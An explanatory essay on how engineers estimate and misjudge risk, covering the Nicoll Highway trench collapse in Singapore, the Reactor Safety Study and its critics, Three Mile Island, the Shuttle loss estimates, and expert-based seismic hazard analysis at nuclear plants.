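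The program could calculate strength in two ways. The designers chose Method A, in which the user enters the friction between the grains and the program works out the strength. For a soil with no other source of strength, a simple model of this kind gives

undrained strength = s′ × sin φ′

where s′ is the average of the vertical and horizontal pressures between the grains and φ′ is the angle of friction. With invented but plausible figures of 160 kilopascals for s′ and 24° for φ′, the strength is about 65 kilopascals. The simple model keeps s′ at 160 while the clay deforms. In real soft clay, the rising water pressure might reduce it to 105, giving a strength of only 43.

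Richard Davies, who investigated the collapse for the LTA, found an error of about this size. He told the meeting that Method A had overestimated the clay's strength by about 50% and underestimated the bending forces in the wall by a factor of two. The alternative, a total stress analysis, avoids the problem because the user enters the undrained strength directly.

In a second, separate error, the designers overestimated how much force the strut connections could take when they calculated it using the British steel code, BS 5950. Many struts were also meant to have splays, angled end pieces that spread the force along the waler, but the builders left some out because the trench's curve made them hard to fit. Davies said that this raised the load on the affected connections by about 30% and that nobody rechecked them. He calculated that a connection designed correctly to BS 5950 would have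 needed twice the capacity.

The builders had also changed the stiffeners on the lower levels, replacing flat steel plates with lengths of C-shaped channel. Stiffeners keep a waler from buckling where a strut presses on it. In physical tests the two types had similar strength, but the channel connections lost strength much more abruptly once they began to fail. The committee thought that if the builders had used plates throughout, the failure would probably have been slower and confined to a small area.

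Partial factors are not meant to cover mistakes like these. The two errors also made each other worse. Davies was asked whether the poor connections would have made the trench collapse if the designers had used the right soil strength. He replied that a conventional design would have had thicker, deeper walls and stronger struts on the eighth level, and could have tolerated a connection failure on the ninth.

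### What the instruments showed

Davies thought the Nicoll Highway collapse was probably one of the best documented ever. Inclinometers on both sides of the trench measured how far the walls had bent at each depth. The north wall curved smoothly, and its foot was held in the Old Alluvium, a firm older soil. The south wall moved further and rotated from the bottom, a sign that its foot was not firmly held. A buried channel crossed the site, and the base of the soft clay dropped by 10 metres from the north side to the south.

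On 17 April, after that day's wall readings, workers began to remove the upper slab of grout. By 1 pm on 20 April, the south wall had moved more than 400 mm. The committee found that the builders had not read the inclinometers at key locations daily during critical periods, so they lost the chance to detect a worsening trend.

The strut force readings were more reassuring because they had stayed below their design values. The Committee of Inquiry found that these readings were wrong and that both the builders and the LTA had relied on them extensively. Experts on both sides later accepted the trends in the readings but not their size. Even accurate readings could have misled the site team, because a connection that has started to yield cannot take much more force, so the force in its strut levels off as the danger grows. A steady reading is good evidence of safety only if the connection is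 well within its capacity, and the designers' error with BS 5950 had undermined that assumption.

Soon after 9 am on the last day, a strut on the ninth level failed at its connection. Over the next six hours, workers heard loud "thung" sounds from the struts. Davies believed that the stronger connections on the eighth level carried the extra load until about 3 pm, when a waler on that level buckled. The trench collapsed half an hour later.

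David Hight, an expert appointed by Nishimatsu, disputed that the design errors made this inevitable. He pointed out that the strut forces had not risen after the excavation passed the ninth level, and that the digging had already moved beyond the buried channel, where the forces should have been greatest. He thought something else must have set off the collapse, and proposed that the posts supporting the struts in the middle of the trench had moved vertically relative to the walls, twisting the connections sideways until they failed.

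His explanation fits the timing and the shape of the wreckage, but it is a weak excuse for continuing to dig. If a small vertical movement could destroy a connection that had already yielded, the trench had too little safety margin left. The builders would also have been monitoring the wrong quantities, since neither wall deflection nor strut force directly measures that kind of movement.

### How the alarm was moved

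The site had predetermined review levels for its instruments, and readings in the section that collapsed repeatedly exceeded them. The builders responded with two back-analyses. In a back-analysis, an engineer adjusts a model's assumptions until it reproduces the measured movement, then uses the adjusted model to predict later movement. The new predictions were higher, so the builders raised the review levels and continued digging.

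Experience elsewhere on the same contract gave the builders some support. World Construction Network reports that walls there had moved by 200 to 400 mm below the excavation and that the work had ended without a collapse. But Davies told the meeting that large movements had occurred only at the section that collapsed. Duncan Nicholson of the engineering firm Arup said that readings from about 70% of the 31 inclinometers along 1.5 kilometres of excavation had exceeded the predicted values.

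If most of the walls on a project move more than predicted, a shared fault in the predictions is a more likely explanation than overcautious levels, and here the predictions did share a fault. But after so many harmless breaches, a site team could easily conclude that the levels were too cautious. The committee concluded that the builders' reliance on past experience was misplaced, because they applied standard remedies without allowing for differences between parts of the site.

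Back-analysis is a legitimate technique, and the observational method depends on learning from measurements in a similar way. But the Singapore Government's summary of the inquiry describes how back-analysis can change "from a benign tool to a treacherous contrivance" once engineers fit curves to justify continuing work. Davies said the builders had only "tweaked parameters" in a model that was unsatisfactory to begin with.

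A model can match the measured movement of the basement wall and still get the force in the struts wrong. Suppose the wall moves 90 mm instead of the expected 60 mm. One engineer reproduces the 90 mm by making the soil in the model less stiff, and the calculated strut force hardly changes. Another makes the soil weaker, and the force rises by half. Both models might predict a final movement of 130 mm, but only the first gives any reason to think that the struts will hold.

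To choose between them, the engineer needs evidence not used in the fitting, such as new soil tests, water pressures or the shape of the bent wall. At the meeting, an engineer asked Davies whether the shape of the Singapore wall might mean that the designers had overestimated the grout slabs rather than the clay. Davies based his answer on separate strength tests of the clay, but conceded that nobody had been able to establish how well the slabs performed.

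A revised forecast also does not show how much movement the structure can survive. The 100 mm limit for the basement was based on the strength of its struts, which a new prediction of 130 mm does not change. If the limit is right, the new prediction is a reason to stop. An engineer could justifiably raise the limit after tests showed that the struts could take more load, or after adding another row of struts. A lower warning level, set only to show that the wall is moving more than expected, is easier to revise, provided that the engineer first checks every strut and connection against the forces in the new model.

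The second back-analysis in Singapore fails this test badly. All the experts at the inquiry agreed that, given its results, work in that section should not have gone ahead, yet the builders used it to justify continuing. They had also already seen one revised forecast fail, which should have lowered their confidence in the model that produced it.

A justified revision also needs someone who is free to refuse it. The LTA had appointed the same person as project director and as the qualified person responsible for supervising the works, a practice the committee strongly discouraged. Nobody ordered work to stop. Stopping alone would not have made the trench safe, because soft clay can keep moving around an open hole. This is why Peck wanted engineers to settle the response in advance. The committee found the contingency plans in Singapore inadequate.

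### Changes to Singapore's rules

The committee's interim report, in September 2004, recommended a proper review of a design and its assumptions whenever any part of the works exceeded its design level. It also recommended that safety factors for temporary structures, such as trench walls and struts, be no lower than those for permanent ones. The government set up a joint committee of its national development and manpower ministries to review construction safety, as *Tunnels and Tunnelling* reported at the time.

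By May 2005 the LTA had changed several practices. Site staff had to report any reading above a trigger value immediately to a committee of senior and project staff. The LTA began hiring independent consultants to check the design of temporary works on all its projects, and it now appointed the instrumentation specialists itself rather than leaving this to the builders. Each site had to keep a risk register. Government inspectors had visited the LTA's other deep excavations and found evacuation plans and drills, but no clear guidance on which events called for immediate evacuation. The ministry said it had since dealt with this.

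The government accepted the final report on 17 May and planned to blacklist Nishimatsu, according to ENR. The committee had recommended that prosecutors consider charges against the company, three of its staff and the LTA's qualified person. The government had announced a new Workplace Safety and Health Act before the inquiry finished. The Act came into force in 2006 and made those who create a risk at work responsible for reducing it.

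The LTA abandoned the original site and moved the station south. The new design had 8 metres of grouted soil, walls 1.5 metres thick that reached into the Old Alluvium, and inclinometers at frequent intervals around the edge. Two and a half years after the collapse, work on the station had only just resumed.

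## The Reactor Safety Study and the estimates that replaced it

The builders at Nicoll Highway could compare their predictions with new measurements every few days. Reactor core melts are too rare for anyone to check an estimate of their frequency this way, so analysts calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which break often enough to count. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, became established in the United States in the 1970s.

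Before then, the official probability of a severe accident was little more than a guess. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for Congress that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

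In 1972 the AEC commissioned a full calculation from a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had handed the AEC's regulatory duties to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

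### Event trees and fault trees

Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel after shutdown, and the fuel melts if nothing carries the heat away. Rasmussen's team therefore had to work out how cooling could fail. They began with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails.

A simplified tree in the study covers four systems after a large pipe breaks: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. Each either works or fails, which gives 16 sequences. But the last three cannot work without electricity, so the eight sequences that start with a power failure reduce to one, leaving nine in total.

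To find how often a sequence occurs, the analyst multiplies along its branches. For a melt that follows a broken pipe and a failure of emergency cooling,

frequency of melt = frequency of pipe break × P(cooling fails | pipe break)

If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and cooling then fails on 1 demand in 100, this sequence melts a core once in a million reactor-years.

Whole safety systems seldom fail, so the team had few records from which to take the second number. They calculated it with a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and works backwards to its causes. For example, safety systems lose electric power if they lose either the alternating current that drives the pumps or the direct current that runs the controls. The analyst adds the chances of these two losses, as with the standby pump and its power supply in the first section. Alternating current fails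 only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two chances. The tree continues downwards until it reaches parts, such as relays, for which failure records exist.

Reactors were too new to supply all these records, so the team also used data from coal and oil power stations and chemical works. Most of the failure rates were so uncertain that the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team used a computer to pick a random value from each range and calculate the result, and repeated this many times to see how widely the results varied.

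The team studied one plant of each main American type. They estimated 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years for the pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid under high pressure, and 3 for the boiling water reactor, which lets the water boil around the fuel. They rounded the average up to 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000, and gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. They stated that their probabilities for accidents that would kill a given number of people could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction.

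The calculation also showed that the leading causes of danger were small leaks and transients. A transient is a disturbance, such as the loss of outside power, that requires the reactor to shut down. The sudden rupture of a large pipe contributed only about a tenth as much. According to an NRC history of the period, fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but their numerical odds were realistic only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to think of the important accident sequences.

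Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other hazards. It put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteor. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later cancers.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying two failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. The standby pump from the first section fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If an identical pump is installed beside it and the two fail independently, both will fail on 1 demand in a million. But the same mechanic may have set both pumps wrongly, or one fire may burn through both power cables. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components that were assumed to fail independently.

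The beta-factor model is the simplest correction. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both. If each pump fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared causes contribute 1 in 10,000 and the independent failures less than 1 in a million. The pair is therefore about a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if all failures were independent. A third identical pump would hardly help, because in this model a shared cause disables all three. Buying the second pump from a different maker, or putting it in another room, might help much more by reducing β.

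A shared cause also changes what one pump's failure implies about the other. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that the second would fail stays at 1 in 1,000 after the first fails a test. With β = 0.1, it is about 1 in 10 until someone finds out what went wrong. The NRC's handbook on plant events has separate guidance for this situation. It also covers the alpha-factor model, which uses the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. This lets analysts allow for causes that disable two pumps out of three.

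Common-cause failures are too rare to estimate well from one plant's records. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses failure reports from the American industry, and its 2020 update uses the most recent 15 years of reports so that the figures reflect current performance. An industry average can still be wrong for a plant where, for example, one crew maintains every pump on the same afternoon.

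In the NRC study, Rasmussen's team warned that assuming all failures are independent can lead to serious errors, and they looked for shared causes at every stage. They narrowed the possible accidents in the pressurised water reactor to 78 important sequences and found that 51 of these required no more than one safety system to fail. Shared causes linking two systems could matter only in the other 27. However, the team had already discarded many sequences as too improbable. If a shared cause made one of those much more likely, a search of the remaining 78 would miss it.

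### The Lewis committee's review

The study soon met opposition. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed its findings, and Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study.

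In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that they could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They thought a factor of 5 was too small and declined to propose another. Their finding undercut the study's claim to precision without rebutting its estimate. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

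The committee's clearest example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Each rod in a boiling water reactor fails to enter about once in 10,000 attempts. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If the rods were independent, it would be one in a trillion. If all the rods failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, it would be one in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

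√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing justified placing the true value midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the bounds would have given about one in two million, 500 times the team's figure. The beta-factor model with β = 0.01 also gives the upper bound. For the shutdown system as a whole, the committee calculated a failure probability only four to five times higher than the study's, using operating experience that included a test failed by a German reactor's shutdown system.

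A common-cause failure had occurred in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a fire in the electrical cables disabled several safety systems that were meant to back one another up. Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final report and put the chance that it could have melted the core at 1 in 300. Part of the calculation concerned four relief valves that stopped working after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air from a shared tank. The team assumed that the valves could have failed at random at any earlier moment. Lewis and colleagues compared this to a car that goes 250 miles on a tank of petrol. The same reasoning would give the car a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

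The committee also objected that the team had extended results from two plants to 100 without allowing for the differences between them. The boiling water reactor in the study had an automatic pump trip that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, and many other reactors lacked it. Other errors overstated the risk. The team took little account of operators' ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry, and they often chose pessimistic values where they were uncertain. Outside experts had struggled to find such errors because the report was hard to follow.

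*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The comparison drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, and the firm had worked on the fault trees for Rasmussen. Its finding that the study was pessimistic therefore deserves some caution, but its agreement that the error bars were too narrow is more convincing.

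In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting the committee's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It kept the method, and staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accidents by importance, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They also had to send Lewis's report to everyone known to have received the original study.

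### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, but the valve then stuck open. The operators did not realise that cooling water was escaping. Their instruments led them to believe that the system was too full, so they reduced the flow of emergency water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

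The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers thus proved more useful than its estimate of total risk, and the Lewis committee had recommended using the study for such rankings.

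The accident is weaker evidence about the total frequency of core melts. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2% at a rate of 1 per 20,000 reactor-years, and about 11% at the study's upper bound. One early accident could be bad luck, but it was reason to take the upper bound seriously.

### The 1990 estimates and accident precursors

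The NRC replaced the study with *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), published in final form in 1990. NUREG-1150 examined five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had used. Where data were missing, it used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' probability judgments. A 1987 draft drew criticism, and in June 1989 the NRC formed a committee of American and foreign experts to review the revised version.

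The new estimates for failures inside the plant were as follows.

| Plant | Reactor type | Average estimate of core damage, per 100,000 reactor-years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | Pressurised water | 4.0 | 0.7 to 13 |
| Peach Bottom | Boiling water | 0.45 | 0.04 to 1.3 |
| Sequoyah | Pressurised water | 5.7 | 1.2 to 18 |
| Grand Gulf | Boiling water | 0.40 | 0.02 to 1.2 |
| Zion | Pressurised water | 34 | 11 to 84 |

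Rasmussen had studied Surry and Peach Bottom. Surry's estimate fell slightly from his figure of 6, and Peach Bottom's fell from 3 to less than 0.5. Zion's estimate was about 85 times Grand Gulf's, which supports the committee's objection to treating two plants as typical of 100. Several safety functions at Zion depended on a single cooling-water system, so its failure could disable them together. The owner's changes to that system cut Zion's estimate to about a fifth.

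Surprisingly, the new ranges are not much wider than the one that Lewis and colleagues had called too narrow. That range extended a factor of 5 in each direction, so its top was 25 times its bottom. The ratio is about 19 for Surry's new range and about 37 for Peach Bottom's. Better data and a clearer method may justify such narrow ranges, but a range covers only the uncertainties included in the model. The ranges for earthquakes were far wider because the experts disagreed about the hazard itself.

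The NRC also began to learn from accidents that almost happened. Its accident precursor programme, which began in 1979 after the Lewis report, looks for events that took a plant part of the way to core damage. Analysts put each event into a risk model and calculate the conditional probability that the core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding up the probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives a rough frequency of core damage:

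estimated frequency = sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

In an invented example, 100 reactors run for ten years and have one precursor with a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a core melt and ten with a 1 in 10,000 chance each. These probabilities sum to 0.006. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives an estimate of 6 core melts per million reactor-years. Analysts can revise this estimate as new precursors occur, even if no core has melted.

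The programme's first report, in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, far above Rasmussen's figure. Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire accounted for much of the estimate, which an industry institute said was much too high. The conditional probabilities also come from risk models, so a fault in those models can carry over into the estimates meant to check them.

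However, a precursor can reveal a danger that analysts underrated. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC later put the chance that this would have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Rasmussen's team had concluded that vessel ruptures added essentially nothing to the overall risk. The hole would have caused a leak, not a rupture of the whole vessel, so it does not refute their conclusion. But it supports the complaint of the Union of Concerned Scientists, in a later critique of plant risk studies, that analysts assume ageing does no damage and treat reactor vessels as fail-proof.

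### Using an estimate that may be wrong

Peer review became a regular part of the work. Under a standard from the engineering societies ASME and the American Nuclear Society, reviewers who did not build a plant's risk model compare it with detailed technical requirements and record where it falls short. The NRC expects the owner to resolve these findings, or show that they do not matter, before relying on the model. Reviewers can check whether the analysts considered common-cause failures properly, but they may share the analysts' blind spots.

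The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, governs how an owner may use such a model to justify a change to a plant's licence. It sets five conditions:

- The change meets existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It preserves defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another.
- It keeps adequate safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
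- The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year as very small. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and will not normally accept a larger increase.

A reactor owner might want to keep a diesel generator out of service for two weeks during repairs instead of three days. Suppose the model predicts that this would add 5 core melts per 10 million reactor-years. As with the notional probabilities in structural codes, this comparison may be sound even if the predicted total is badly wrong, which is why the Lewis committee preferred comparisons. But the comparison fails if the model omits a hazard that the change makes more dangerous, such as a storm that cuts off the grid for days. Defence in depth and safety margins are partly meant to protect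 against such omissions, since neither depends on the model being complete.

The guide still relies partly on absolute figures, because the owner must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 if the increase is more than very small. But a doubtful estimate does less harm as one of five conditions than as the sole reason for approval.

### Predictions and the accident record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, about one core should have melted in that time. Five large power reactors have had severe core melts in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so. Counts that include smaller and experimental reactors are higher.

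One tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so counting them as independent events would repeat the mistake about the pumps. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 8%. This is some evidence against the central estimate, but far from conclusive. Both observed rates are also below the study's upper bound of about 1 in 3,300.

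Lower estimates fit the accident record even less well. If the average reactor had a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 1,000. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the industry's predictions with the record and concluded that it rules them out with high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety standards between periods and regions.

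Defenders of risk assessment reply that the comparison includes accidents the estimates did not cover. Rasmussen studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one severe core melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of at least one was about 22%, so the American record does not contradict it. Owners also modified their plants after each accident, so the older record may overstate the present risk. Many published estimates covered only failures that start inside the plant and were not meant to include tsunamis.

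The last reply defends the calculation but makes it less useful. People who live near a reactor need to know the chance of a melt from any cause, and analysts who exclude each new kind of accident after it happens can never be proved wrong. The point about differences between plants is stronger. Estimates for five American plants differed by a factor of 85, so a worldwide average cannot show that the estimate for a particular plant is wrong, although it does show that a very low figure for one good plant is not a reliable forecast for all of them.

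### The Space Shuttle

Rasmussen's team had borrowed many of their methods from the American military and space programmes. Yet when NASA built the Space Shuttle, it relied mainly on qualitative reviews of what could fail, and had no agreed figure for the chance of losing one. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

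*Columbia* broke up in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at management's. The shuttle record therefore refutes management's estimate far more decisively than the reactor record refutes Rasmussen's.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts applied their latest risk model to the Shuttle as it had originally flown, including dangers that nobody had recognised at the time. They put the risk on the first flights at roughly 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 90 by the end. The 1 in 10 figure is also defeasible. If every early flight had carried that risk, the Shuttle would have had only about an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s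 last one, so either the early crews were lucky or the estimate is somewhat too high.

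## Earthquake and tsunami hazard at nuclear plants

A strong earthquake can damage every pump and cable in a reactor at once, so analysts need to know how often the ground under a plant will shake hard. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that geologists do not fully understand what causes them. Analysts therefore rely on specialists' judgement for plants in that region, and in the 1980s two large studies produced very different estimates for the same plants.

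Both used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how many times a year, on average, the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. For a peak acceleration a,

yearly frequency of shaking above a = sum over all sources of [earthquakes per year × P(shaking exceeds a | earthquake)]

A source is a fault or a wider zone where earthquakes occur. The probability comes from a ground-motion model, an equation that predicts shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and its distance from the site. Engineers state the acceleration as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

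### Two studies and Expert 5

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the NRC. Its staff questioned experts individually and combined their answers. In the other study, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the electricity industry, grouped its geoscientists into teams and had its own analysts choose and weight three ground-motion models. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most eastern sites, while their medians were much closer.

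Expert 5, one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, strongly influenced its mean hazard estimates. *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves at Department of Energy Sites* (1992), a US Department of Energy (DOE) standard, describes the objections to this expert's model. Expert 5 had adapted western data to the eastern United States, and two reviewers questioned the model's derivation and its fit to eastern records.

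A simple average gives an outlier great influence when estimates differ by factors of ten. Suppose that four experts put the frequency of some level of shaking at 1 in 100,000 per year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 21 in 100,000, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. DOE noted that Livermore's means generally lay above the 85th percentile of its results. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, a preliminary revision cut Livermore's mean frequency of shaking above about 0.2 g by a factor of about 8. Other experts had also revised their inputs, so the reduction cannot be attributed to Expert 5 alone.

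As an interim rule, DOE allowed its sites to use the median curves from both studies, without Expert 5's model. Leaving out that model was reasonable because the reviewers had undercut it. The choice of the median is harder to defend. DOE preferred it as the most stable estimate, but a median is stable partly because it does not depend on how high the highest estimates are, and some of those might be right. One of the same reviewers also thought some estimates might be too low, because some EPRI teams might have underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

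### The committee's procedure

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on the Lewis committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. The new committee decided not to rule on which hazard study was correct. It concluded that hazard studies often disagreed more because of how analysts gathered and combined judgements than because of the geology.

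Livermore's analysts, for example, had limited their contact with the experts to avoid influencing them, and the experts had little chance to challenge one another. Weighting the experts equally then gave an isolated opinion too much influence. Budnitz and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a panel enlarged to include the whole field. In a field of nine experts, if one member of a five-person panel holds a view that nobody else shares, that view should get a weight of one-ninth rather than one-fifth.

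The committee therefore wanted a panel to represent the views of the whole informed community, instead of just averaging its own members' opinions. It did not expect experts to agree on the right model. In its trial workshops, the experts still preferred different ground-motion models after long discussion, but they gave very similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

The current version of the procedure is in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018. Its aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers its upper and lower limits. To reach this distribution, the procedure separates several roles:

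- A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it against questions.
- A resource expert presents data impartially, including their limitations.
- An evaluator weighs all the models and data without favouring any of them. The evaluators then act as integrators, building the final distribution.
- A peer reviewer follows the study throughout and checks both the procedure and the technical justification.

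One person may change roles, provided that everyone knows. A scientist can argue for a model but must then be willing to criticise it as an evaluator. Peer reviewers must be satisfied that the evaluators have justified the final model, even if they disagree with it.

The four levels of study differ in how many people take part and how much they interact. Budnitz and colleagues explain the first three using the example of a bridge in southeastern Illinois. At Level 1, a small team would read the published research on local earthquakes. At Level 2, it would also contact the researchers, perhaps asking one why he thinks large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years. For a very important bridge, a Level 3 study would bring the rival researchers together in workshops to question one another. At Level 4, a facilitator leads a panel of separate evaluators and combines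 their assessments. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring for a regulator.

The guidelines are also meant to stop experts from steering towards a familiar answer. Analysts may show early results only as ratios to a reference case, so that nobody can see whether the hazard is likely to exceed the level the plant was built for. A National Academies review panel thought the committee's most important message was that careful selection of experts and skilful discussion could improve a study. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show that a study has captured the right distribution, so confidence in the result depends on how faithfully people followed the procedure.

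### A small logic tree

Evaluators record their judgements in a logic tree, which branches wherever more than one assumption is defensible. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. The analyst calculates the hazard along every path and multiplies the path's weights to get the weight of that result.

Suppose a fault near a reactor produces a large earthquake either every 1,000 years or every 250 years, and the evaluators give each possibility a weight of 0.5. They have two ground-motion models. Model A, with a weight of 0.8, gives a 1% chance that such an earthquake shakes the plant harder than 0.5 g. Model B, with a weight of 0.2, gives a 25% chance.

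| Time between earthquakes | Ground-motion model | Weight of path | Frequency of shaking above 0.5 g, per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | A | 0.4 | 1 |
| 250 years | A | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1,000 years | B | 0.1 | 25 |
| 250 years | B | 0.1 | 100 |

The median is 4 per 100,000 years, because the first two paths hold 80% of the weight and the running total passes one half at the second. The mean is

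0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

The mean is more than three times the median, and Model B accounts for 86% of the mean. If the evaluators halved Model B's weight to 0.1, the mean would fall to 8.5 and the median would stay at 4. The choice between mean and median matters because American regulators usually compare mean hazards at frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. At 0.5 g, this plant's mean is above that band and its median is inside it.

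The NRC forbids evaluators from including a model they disbelieve, with a very low weight, just to look thorough, partly because the model can have unforeseen effects on the result. But it also warns that experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, especially if they consider only published models.

The NRC, DOE and EPRI used the procedure in a joint Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, published in 2012 to replace source models from the 1980s. One of its forks concerned the New Madrid faults near the Mississippi River, which produced several major earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. Geological evidence points to similar sequences around the years 900 and 1450, or about one every 500 years. But satellite measurements show little strain building up, and some geologists suspect that the faults are becoming inactive. The evaluators gave a weight of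 0.9 to all the faults still being in an active period and 0.1 to alternatives in which some or all were not.

A minority view can raise the mean hazard far more than it can lower it. If the active branch has a weight of 0.9 and one sequence every 500 years, and the quiet branch has a weight of 0.1 and no sequences, the mean frequency is 0.9 / 500, or about 1 in 560 per year. The quiet branch therefore lowers the mean by only a tenth. In the small tree, giving the alarming Model B the same weight of 0.1 more than triples the mean, from 2.5 to 8.5.

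### Whether weights are probabilities

In 2005 the hazard specialists Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected to treating such weights as probabilities. Weights are probabilities in the ordinary sense only if exactly one branch is true. But ground-motion models often share data and assumptions, and all of them may be wrong. On this view, a weight of 0.2 expresses how much merit the evaluators see in a model, and the mean hazard has no clear meaning. Abrahamson and Bommer preferred to choose a percentile of the results, such as the median or the 85th, according to how cautious the decision should be.

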